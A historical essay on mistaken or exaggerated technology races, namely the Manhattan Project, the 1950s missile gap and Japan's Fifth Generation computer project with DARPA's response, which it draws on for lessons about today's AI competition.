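One rival, the Soviet Union, did learn of the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist then serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from recent foreign journals. According to a profile in Scientific Russia, he inferred, correctly, that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. American secrecy, which was meant to keep the project from the Germans, had revealed it to a Soviet physicist. German scientists, by contrast, kept publishing. According to Popp and colleagues, Soviet scientists concluded from a wartime book on cosmic rays edited by Heisenberg that Germany was not working on a bomb.

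Moscow had sources other than Flyorov, and its interest in atomic weapons was not solely a response to the Americans. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged the military use of atomic energy in February 1941, before Germany invaded. A spy in London sent the MAUD report to Moscow that October, but Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap, and the German army was close to the capital. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence that included news of German work.

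The Soviet project stayed small for three years. In May 1945 Beria and Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, were asking for another 400 people. Stalin turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the stolen intelligence, though more slowly, but says they would then have lacked the challenge of Hiroshima. The Allies had set out to match a German programme that hardly existed, and their success gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to expand its own.

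### A mistaken sprint?

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield uses this story to warn people who may one day think they must beat China to advanced AI. He pairs Szilárd with Daniel Ellsberg, an American defence analyst who believed the Soviet Union led in missiles. He calls the Manhattan Project a "sprint", since it took 0.4 per cent of American national income in its peak year. The scientists who pressed for it thought they were racing Hitler. Because they were not, Belfield argues, the main effect of their work was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He suggests that the chances of international control might have been much better if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

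The decade is a guess, which assumes that the United States would not have spent so much in peacetime, which is plausible, and that no other country would have built a bomb much sooner. Britain had decided in 1941 to build one, and Soviet physicists had already calculated that it would need about 10 kilograms of uranium 235. But neither country could easily have spared the resources for a crash programme during the war, and Belfield is right that the Soviet crash programme of 1945 owed a great deal to espionage.

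A more serious objection is that he judges the scientists by what they learned later. One reader commented beneath the essay that a murderous regime might have got the bomb first and become a permanent power over Europe or more, and that building it was the right decision given what people knew. The stag hunt also favours building if holding back while the other side races is worth −100 instead of 0, because restraint is then the better choice only if the rival is more than 99 per cent likely to be holding back. The game fits loosely because the two countries were already at war, but nobody in 1941 could have been that sure that Germany was holding back.

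Belfield accepts most of this. He writes in the essay that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given the information they had then, and in his replies he calls their actions between 1939 and 1942 defensible. His stronger complaint is that better information would have been valuable in 1942 and 1943, and that the work continued after it arrived in 1944.

The case for starting the bomb project did not justify continuing it once the German threat had faded. The chance of a German bomb was very small after November 1944, and nil after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Continuing required separate arguments about Japan or the Soviet Union, and the hope of ending the Pacific war sooner persuaded many decent people. But Szilárd and Einstein had not made these arguments in 1939, and most of the scientists who had joined to stop Hitler had no say in the new purpose. Another reader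 suggested that people who have invested heavily in such a project are much less likely to give it up when the evidence turns against it. Belfield agreed, and thought that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

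## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs while the United States had a few dozen, and politicians called the difference the missile gap. Unlike the Allies who feared a German bomb in 1942 with almost no intelligence to go on, the Americans of the late 1950s had spy planes, radar and teams of analysts. Yet in August 1960 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) forecast that the Soviet Union would have 150 ICBM launchers the following summer, and it turned out to have four.

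### The bomber gap

The error began with aircraft. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, which seemed able to reach the United States. US Air Force analysts guessed that the Soviets had built about twice that number. They calculated the floor space of the Moscow factory and assumed that it ran two shifts and that a second factory would follow. In 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint forecast of the American intelligence agencies, projected that the Soviets would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

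In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan explains what went wrong. The air force assumed that the Soviets wanted to strike a long list of American targets, and its own studies showed that this would take about 500 bombers, so evidence pointing to 500 looked right. At the CIA, economists under Edward Proctor studied photographs of the bombers' tail numbers and found some ending in 20 to 24 and in 30 to 34, but none ending in 25 to 29. The factory was building in batches of five, not ten as the air force had assumed, so the Soviets had about half as many Bisons as the forecasters thought.

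The two sides were still arguing when the Soviets launched Sputnik. The agencies then dropped their estimate of 500 Soviet bombers and decided that the Soviets had switched to missiles. This let the agencies keep their view of Soviet aims.

### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and could do little but transmit a beep. It alarmed people because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could presumably also drop a warhead on Washington. Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in long-range rockets, and a third expected a world war by the early 1960s. President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". According to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik*, his approval rating fell from almost 80 per cent in late 1956 to about 50 per cent a year later.

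In early November 1957 a panel of defence experts gave Eisenhower a secret report that he had commissioned before Sputnik. The Gaither Report, named after the panel's chairman, Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation, warned that by late 1959 the country might be "critically vulnerable" to Soviet missiles, and that an attack could kill or injure as many as half of all Americans. The panel wanted roughly 44 billion dollars of extra spending over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters. Someone leaked the report to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

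Eisenhower had better information than the panel. Since 1956 he had seen photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew over the Soviet Union at about 80,000 feet, and they showed no preparations for a first strike. The panel's members did not know the U-2 existed. In 1958 he also sent an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and learned how many of its assumptions had proved false. But he could not explain his calm in public without admitting that American planes were violating Soviet airspace, so the public heard mostly from people who knew less.

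### Five hundred missiles

In December 1957 the intelligence agencies agreed on a special estimate, SNIE 11-10-57, now public as the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviets to have up to 10 prototype missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first. According to a CIA briefing, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, they had previously not expected the first missiles until 1960 or 1961.

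The direct evidence consisted of four launches from a new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of which had carried the Sputniks. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought that the Soviets had not yet begun flight-testing a specific ICBM. The agencies noted that they had "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles. According to Kaplan, air force intelligence had simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

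The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. He was bluffing. The rocket that had launched Sputnik, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon because its supercooled propellant could not stay in the tanks for long and every launch site needed a huge amount of equipment. The Soviets put only a few into service and worked on smaller missiles to replace them.

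### Missiles that nobody could find

By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had fired six ICBMs and then stopped for a while. Supporters of the air force began to say that the CIA was hiding the true number. One of them was Thomas Lanphier, a war hero who now worked for Convair, the company that made America's Atlas ICBM. He took this claim to Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions and a former secretary of the air force, and in August they went to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA.

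Lanphier argued that nobody could deploy 100 missiles in a year or two after only six tests, since in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty. The forecast and the test count did contradict each other, but Lanphier trusted the forecast and decided that the count must be wrong. Over the following months, Dulles's staff concluded instead that the forecast was wrong.

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), by two CIA officers, describes the search that followed. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts learned that the Soviets had carried out 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected by then, and concluded that they were working at a deliberate pace and had no crash programme. Analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy 500 missiles and calculated that the Soviets would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any sign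 of them. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range.

The air force answered, correctly, that the others had not looked everywhere, since the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, went further. In briefings, General George Keegan claimed to show Soviet missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Like General Groves with the German bomb, these officers were asking for proof that something did not exist.

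Politicians also distrusted estimates that took Soviet plans into account. In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do, not only what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the standard had changed. In 1909 a British clerk had similarly advised judging the Germans by what they could do. Judging a rival this way made sense as a precaution, but in both cases people went on to treat the worst case as the likely one.

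### Who gained

The armed services produced most of the military intelligence, and their forecasts closely matched their budget interests. The air force, which wanted thousands of missiles, forecast the most Soviet ones. The army and the navy, which competed with it for money, forecast the fewest. Convair stood to sell more Atlas missiles, and Symington had an issue to campaign on in 1960. Khrushchev also gained for a time, because he could threaten the West with weapons he didn't have.

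The army and navy had as strong a motive to give low numbers as the air force had to give high ones, so a low number was not necessarily a sign of honesty. Kaplan adds that the head of naval intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. CIA analysts, who had no weapons to promote, still forecast far too many missiles. They had doubted the high estimates of Soviet bombers and then of missiles, but even in 1957 they did not doubt that the Soviet Union wanted a large force aimed at the United States.

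No American politician benefited more from the missile gap than John F. Kennedy. In a 1960 campaign speech in Florida, quoted in Shmoop's student guide *Science & Technology in Cold War*, he warned that the Soviet Union would soon be "outproducing us two or three to one" in missiles. That ratio was in line with official estimates. The American schedule of 1957 called for 65 Atlas missiles by 1961, while the CIA expected 150 Soviet launchers that summer and the air force expected 200, or 2.3 and 3.1 Soviet launchers for each American missile. An employee of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, later recalled that the press of the time had credited the Soviets with hundreds of launchers and the United States with none.

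### What the satellites found

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. His route would have taken him over Plesetsk, in the north, where the Soviets were building launchers for the SS-6. If he had reached it, the argument over the missile gap might have ended a year earlier. Instead, the United States stopped its U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

In August 1960, after more than a year of failures, a satellite of the secret CORONA programme returned film to earth. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many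 missiles. Better photographs followed that summer.

The official forecasts then fell quickly. The December 1957 figures are for missiles and the later ones are for launchers, which matter more because a missile cannot be fired without one. The February 1960 and June 1961 figures and the true numbers come from Parkinson and Potter. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

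| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 | Air force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57, December 1957 | up to 500 | 500 | – | – |
| NIE 11-8-59, February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 | 640 |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 (CIA view) | 150 | – | 400 | 700 |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | 10–25 | – | 75–125 | 250 |
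| Actually deployed | 4 | 38 | 91 | 91 |

The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) ended belief in the missile gap inside the government, although the air force still insisted that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. It was also the first estimate to forecast the next few years correctly, since the Soviets had 91 launchers in mid-1963, which was within its predicted range.

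In the same estimate, the agencies believed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, most of them within reach of western Europe. This figure hardly changed with the new photographs, and the analysts became more confident in it. Soviet missiles were a real threat to Europe throughout, even though the missile threat to America was mostly imaginary.

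### What the United States built

In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he could find no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, solid-fuel missiles that could launch from underground silos within minutes. It also had 54 larger Titan missiles and 41 submarines carrying 656 Polaris missiles. The air force puts the price of a Minuteman III, a later model, at 7 million dollars. At that price 1,000 missiles would cost 7 billion dollars, not including the silos.

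Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl call this a mistaken sprint in their 2022 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that it hastened the arrival of ICBMs, and so the present situation in which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Their argument is stronger on the size of the force than on its timing, because the air force was already developing the Atlas and Titan before Sputnik, and the United States would have had ICBMs by about 1960 anyway.

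The missile gap doesn't fully explain the size of the Minuteman force, because McNamara settled on 1,000 missiles after satellites had shown that the gap was false. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), McNamara agreed with White House advisers that fewer than half as many would be enough, but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being murdered. The air force was asking for about 3,000. As with the Manhattan Project, people had developed a stake in the programme that outlasted the original reason for it.

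The Soviet Union was now behind, and its leaders knew it. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to protect Fidel Castro's government and partly, most historians think, to make up for the American lead. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviets built ICBMs rapidly. By October 1972 they had an estimated 1,527 launchers, and the Americans had 1,054. The American build-up is an obvious part of the explanation, but in 1961 the intelligence agencies and Penkovsky had already believed that the Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. Nobody can say how many the Soviets would have built if the Americans had stopped at 400.

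### Ellsberg learns the number

Daniel Ellsberg came to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the air force, in 1958. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) he describes working seventy-hour weeks that first summer. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. RAND saw only the air force's intelligence. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 missiles, and they did not know that some agencies were predicting 50.

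Ellsberg writes that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. The declassified September text gives 10 to 25 launchers, so he may have been remembering a later or more secret count, though the CIA eventually settled on four.

The Soviets could have built far more missiles in the years when a surprise attack might have worked, but they didn't. To Ellsberg this "virtually demolished" the idea that they were set on conquering the world as Hitler had been. The CIA thought instead that the Soviet leaders had found their first missile too cumbersome and were waiting for a better one. Both explanations could be partly true, but Ellsberg's is more open to doubt, because the later Soviet build-up shows that they did want a large force. His stronger point is that a government bent on a surprise attack would probably not have waited.

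That October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech, influenced by Ellsberg, to tell the Soviets that Washington knew they were bluffing. Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days earlier, and Ellsberg came to think that the speech had humiliated Khrushchev at a bad moment and perhaps contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. On 30 October the Soviets exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech, so it was not a reply to Gilpatric.

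### Schools, laboratories and the Moon

The alarm also led the government to fund things that many Americans still value. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about a billion dollars over four years for student loans, school laboratories and the teaching of science and languages. It was one of the first large federal education programs. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) that February with an initial 520 million dollars, and ARPA later funded the computer network from which the internet grew. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened in October, and its spending rose from about 145 million dollars in 1959 to 5.9 billion in 1966. But Eisenhower cut spending on hospitals and urban development to help pay for the larger military budget.

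These results are why politicians still speak hopefully of a "Sputnik moment", as some did when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful AI model in January 2025. Congress needed a shock before it would fund the schools and laboratories, and Eisenhower was reportedly dismayed by what he learned about American schooling. But the funding did not depend on false forecasts of a missile gap. Sputnik was real, anyone with a radio could hear it, and the education act passed while Eisenhower was resisting claims that the gap existed.

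Kennedy declared a race to the Moon in May 1961, but the United States had no formal competitor until August 1964, when the Soviet leadership approved a landing programme of its own. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint expedition at the United Nations, asking why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition". Khrushchev did not accept, and said the next month that the Soviet Union had no current plans to send cosmonauts there. Kennedy was killed in November, and in December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with another country without congressional consent. The United States carried out the Apollo programme alone, at a cost of about 25 billion dollars.

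### Haste

The first accident of the period, which hurt nobody, involved the US Navy's Vanguard rocket. The Navy had planned a careful series of test flights before trying to launch a full satellite, but after the second Sputnik it rushed a test rocket into service as America's answer. On 6 December 1957, the rocket rose four feet, fell back and exploded on live television.

The worst accident took place at Tyuratam on 24 October 1960, when an SS-7, the missile meant to replace the SS-6, blew up on its launch pad. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, died with dozens of others, perhaps more than a hundred. Historians blame his impatience. He wanted the missile to fly before the anniversary of the Revolution on 7 November, and kept engineers working on it after it had been fuelled. The Soviet press reported that he had died in an air crash, and American analysts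 took months to work out what had happened from flights into the area and spies' reports.

In January 1967 a fire killed three American astronauts in an Apollo capsule during a ground test. Investigators found poor design and careless workmanship, and flight director Gene Kranz told his staff they had been too eager to keep to the schedule. In April the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of his Soyuz spacecraft failed. Its unmanned test flights had gone badly, and historians generally think Soviet officials sent him up anyway because they wanted a success to celebrate. Space flight is dangerous even without a race, but in each of these cases people went ahead when they had reason to wait.

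### The error in the other direction

Albert Wohlstetter, also of RAND, had spread some of the alarm. In a famous 1959 article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", he argued that the number of missiles on each side mattered less than whether American bombers could survive a surprise attack and strike back, and that they probably could not. In 1974, in *Foreign Policy*, he challenged what he saw as a new myth, that Americans always exaggerated Soviet strength. He compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress since 1962 with the missiles and bombers that the Soviets later deployed. In 42 of 51 cases, even the top of the American range was too low.

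The United States also underestimated Soviet missile progress. David (2020) shows from declassified files that American intelligence missed almost every important Soviet missile breakthrough up to 1957, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that the Soviets had decided "they have lost the quantitative race" and were not trying to catch up, but within about five years they had more ICBMs than the United States. Wohlstetter also pointed out that American spending on long-range nuclear forces had fallen in real terms for much of the 1960s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two countries were endlessly pushing each other to build more.

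Critics, including the political scientist Michael Nacht, objected to his choice of measures. His comparison began in 1962, just after the largest overestimate. It counted launchers and bombers, which the Soviets were building fast, and left out things Americans had exaggerated in the same years. For example, some analysts mistook a Soviet anti-aircraft system for a missile defence, and the Pentagon cited such defences as a reason to put several warheads on each American missile. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, compared the two powers to apes on a treadmill and wanted the United States to try stepping off.

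Wohlstetter had shown that American forecasts could be badly wrong in either direction, though his critics were right that he had not shown them to be too low in general. Errors in both directions weaken any simple rule against believing in races. Someone who knew the missile gap story in 1965 would have been inclined to trust McNamara. Belfield and Ruhl accept part of this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They say that not all sprints are mistaken and not all mistaken ones are dangerous, and they recommend gathering as much intelligence as possible.

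Some of the American measures also made sense however many missiles the Soviets had. A missile submarine that the Soviets could not find, or a bomber force spread over more airfields, would deter an attack by 10 missiles as well as one by 500. Both threatened a surprise attack on the Soviet Union less plainly than a thousand accurate land-based missiles did. Wohlstetter's 1959 argument supported such measures, although his fears came from air force figures. The air force accepted the parts that gave it more aircraft and more flying, but resisted his proposal for bomb-proof shelters, which would have protected the bombers it already had.

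## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the American response, 1981 to 1993

In October 1981 the Japanese government told an international conference in Tokyo that it planned to spend about ten years building a new kind of computer that could reason. Some of the foreign scientists who heard this warned their governments that Japan was about to take over the computer industry. The American government responded through DARPA, the defence research agency founded during the alarm over Sputnik, and spent more than twice as much as Japan. DARPA's leaders had been to Japan and thought the project was taking the wrong approach, but they still used it to get money from Congress.

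### A machine for reasoning

Engineers counted four generations of computers by their parts, which had gone from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to chips with more and more circuits. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a fifth generation that would differ in what it did, and set up an institute called ICOT for the work. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes the core task as drawing logical inferences from stores of knowledge.

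Suppose a computer holds the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and that Ben is Chie's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Chie's grandparent, the computer searches for people who fit the rule and finds Aiko. With millions of facts this can take a very long time, so the Japanese planned machines with many processors that would search at once. They based their software on logic programming, which Alain Colmerauer in Marseilles and Robert Kowalski in London had invented, and on its best-known language, Prolog.

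ICOT opened in 1982. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy (1983) described it as having about 40 engineers, all under 35, on loan from the leading Japanese computer companies for three years each. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the plan had three stages, and the budget for each was to depend on the results of the one before. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, about 417 million dollars, and the staff at around 100.

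McCarthy thought that many Japanese felt uneasy about how much their industry owed to imported science, and that the project was an attempt to produce some of their own. He expected the parallel machines to work, since building them was "a straightforward engineering task". He doubted that the project would reach its larger goal of computers that handled knowledge intelligently, because that would require common sense, his own field, and when he asked at ICOT who was working on it, he was told that nobody was.

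### The alarm abroad

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck did the most to present the project as a race. Feigenbaum was a leading developer of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, subtitled "Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World", predicted that Japan would largely succeed and that the United States would fall behind without a similar national effort. Lehmann-Haupt (1983), reviewing it for the New York Times News Service, said it pointed at Japan "with a trembling finger".

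Feigenbaum also told a congressional committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing", and recommended DARPA, which had long funded him, as one of the bodies that could meet the challenge. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the fullest history of the American programme, reports that other computer scientists derided him as Chicken Little, but Congress took him seriously.

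In a review of the book for *Reason* magazine, McCarthy objected to the "apocalyptic language" around the project, which suggested that only one country's computer industry could survive. In his notes for the review, he wrote that journalists keep readers' attention by threatening them with death.

The contest between Japan and the United States was a trade rivalry rather than an arms race. Americans had reason to worry, since Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and had already taken much of the market for cars and televisions. But these were commercial losses to an ally, and the two governments' AI projects had different aims. MITI wanted better computers for business and a reputation for original research, while DARPA wanted intelligent machines for the armed forces. Each knew of the other's work, but there is little sign that MITI changed its plans in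 response to DARPA's.

Japan also welcomed participation from its rivals. It had invited Britain to join the project, and in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) describes working in Tokyo as an American visitor in 1987 and 1988 on a grant from a joint programme of ICOT and America's National Science Foundation.

### Programmes to match

In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called a meeting of 18 industry leaders in Florida. It led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company in Austin, Texas, that several competing firms jointly owned. Members chose which programmes to support and paid a joining fee of 150,000 dollars, which later rose to a million. Those that paid for a programme had three years' exclusive use of its patents. Firms had feared that such cooperation would break antitrust law, so Congress reduced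 the damages they would face if it did. MCC's members did not want government money or the interference that came with it.

After a British delegation attended the 1981 conference, Britain set up its own programme, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee that proposed it. The European Community launched ESPRIT, which paid companies and universities in different member countries to do research together. Japan was only part of the reason, because European firms were at least as worried about IBM.

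| Programme | Years | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | 417 million dollars |
| Strategic Computing (DARPA) | 1983–1993 | 1 billion dollars |
| MCC (American companies) | from 1983 | 300 million dollars in its first eight years |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–1990 | 350 million pounds, 200 million of it from the government |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ecus (the forerunner of the euro), half from the Community |

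### The Japan card

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought that American work on chips, parallel computers and AI was ready for a large investment after years of thin funding. In his first proposal, in September 1982, he gave competition with Japan as the reason and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". He asked for between 648 and 730 million dollars over six years. In his next version, in May 1983, he named the Soviet Union as the rival instead of Japan. He put the cost of the first phase at 689 million dollars, which was within the range of his original request.

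In Congress, competition with Japan was the more persuasive argument for funding. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Cooper had asked for 50 million dollars for the first year, and Battista urged him to spend substantially more.

According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that it was far behind the United States in computers and AI and heading in the wrong direction. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper told the historians years later. He said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress and had gone to Japan to collect material for it.

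This charge is more serious than any the evidence supports against the British Admiralty of 1909, which believed its own forecasts. It rests on Cooper's memory, and officials sometimes exaggerate their own cunning. Others at the Pentagon were sincerely worried about the Fifth Generation, particularly Cooper's superior, Richard DeLauer. Michael Dertouzos of MIT recalled that when he heard of the plan he "got on the horn and started screaming". Cooper took advantage of a fear that others had spread. In December 1983 President Reagan signed the law that funded the programme.

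### Promises to the armed services

Kahn wanted to fund good research and let uses emerge from it, but Cooper knew that Congress and the generals would want to see products. While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer who had recently joined the agency, rewrite the plan around three military applications, one for each service.

| Application | What the 1983 plan promised | What came of it |
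|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (army) | A robot scout that could cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h | 20 km/h on a test road; cancelled in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate (air force) | A computer that would help a pilot with flying, navigation and tactics during combat | Went as far as simulators, and never entered service |
| Battle management (navy) | A system of 20,000 rules to judge enemy forces and propose plans | The Pacific Fleet used a test version in its daily work |

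The plan depended on technology that did not yet exist. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, while the army's vehicle would need to apply 7,000 a second. Kahn disliked the plan's timetable, which had milestones running to 1993, and compared it to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe, before they left, what they would find.

### Objections at the time

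Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that began as an email discussion about nuclear war at a Xerox laboratory in California, incorporated in March 1983. Its members' main objections to Strategic Computing were that the military applications would turn all the research, even work on chips, toward what they called "killer robots", and that machines would decide for themselves whom to attack. They said a robot scout might soon become a robot tank, and asked who would teach it to recognize friendly troops, or women and children in its path.

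The group also thought computers too unreliable to control nuclear weapons, and suspected that the programme was a cover for Reagan's missile defence plan, which he announced the same month. The suspicion was partly wrong, because Cooper privately thought missile defence would not work and was glad to hand its technologies to another office. But when senators asked him how a president could approve firing on Soviet missiles in the short time available, he called one of their arguments spurious. Joseph Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him not to want the missile programme "in the hands of a man like you".

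Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel made a more practical objection in 1984. Robert Everett, who ran the defence research company MITRE, thought the armed services needed to understand their problems better before they bought more computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended better microcomputers, which companies were already developing quickly. Their dissent appeared in a report that otherwise supported the programme, which Congress had funded a year earlier.

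McCarthy's third alternative was to fund the best proposals researchers sent in. He thought a single government plan would favour whoever was best at politics, and noted that in 1960 the government had refused to support the approach behind modern integrated circuits.

### Eight tons, painted white

The land vehicle is the clearest example of how the promises affected the research. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built it near Denver on a contract worth $10.6 million for the first 42 months. DARPA intended the vehicle's requirements to draw new technology out of the universities. But it signed the research contracts after work on the vehicle had begun, some of them more than a year after, and then added an extra public demonstration for May 1985, so Martin Marietta had to use equipment it could buy immediately.

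The vehicle passed that test, covering 1,016 metres in about 18 minutes. Its engineers then found that detecting a road with cameras was much harder than they had expected. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and low autumn sun on the polished pebbles in the road surface all caused problems, and no single program could follow every kind of road. Preparing for demonstrations took so much time that university researchers could seldom try their own software on the vehicle.

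In 1987 DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle became the first vehicle to drive itself across open country, around gullies and bushes, on a route it had worked out from a digital map. But at a DARPA review that November, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University said the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle the following April, after it had cost more than 13 million dollars. The army had never asked for it, and one officer pointed out that it would be an easy target because it was large, slow and white.

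Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile put its own cameras and computers in a Chevrolet van. Its researchers drove slowly, tried risky ideas and did not have to impress an audience. By 1995 the project had used five vehicles, including an army truck that reached 62 miles per hour on a highway.

### The money runs down

By the end of 1985 the programme was paying for 92 projects at 60 institutions, but Cooper, Kahn and Conway had all left the agency. A budget crisis in 1986 forced cuts, and the software meant for every kind of expert system did not work well enough to use in the applications. In late 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought little of expert systems and cut AI research sharply, arguing that the agency should wait for a promising technology, as a surfer waits for a wave, and then ride it.

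Parallel computing looked like such a wave, and DARPA gradually renamed the effort "high performance computing" and dropped machine intelligence as its goal. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme had technical successes but never achieved the intelligence it had promised. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its support before they finished, so they had no reason to flatter it. Gwern's review of their book, *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that many of the goals may have been out of reach at the time, however well DARPA managed the work.

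### How the Japanese project ended

ICOT finished its parallel machines in 1992, and the project closed in March 1993 after a final year of evaluation and improvement. Its own history calls the main machine the fastest in the world at processing symbols. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism and the use of logic to design machines and software together. Bibel, a German specialist in logic, was a sympathetic judge, but the engineering had worked, as McCarthy had predicted.

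Few people wanted to buy such a machine. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so fast that a cheap workstation could run the same kinds of programs, and most programmers did not use Prolog. Computers with common sense never appeared. Japan did not take over the computer industry, and ICOT released its software free to anyone who wanted it.

### Harm and gain

The military showpieces took less money than CPSR feared. In the plan of May 1983, they accounted for $130.5 million of the $689 million, about a fifth. They did more harm in other ways, because researchers had to work to a timetable that suited Congress, and companies avoided new ideas that might fail in front of reporters.

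Inflated promises also helped discredit the field. In the late 1980s, investors lost interest in expert systems, companies that sold specialized AI computers collapsed, and some researchers stopped calling their work AI. People in the field call this period an "AI winter". Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation were only part of the cause, since companies had oversold expert systems on their own. In 1983, McCarthy was already complaining that the hope of quick applications had drawn too many students away from basic research.

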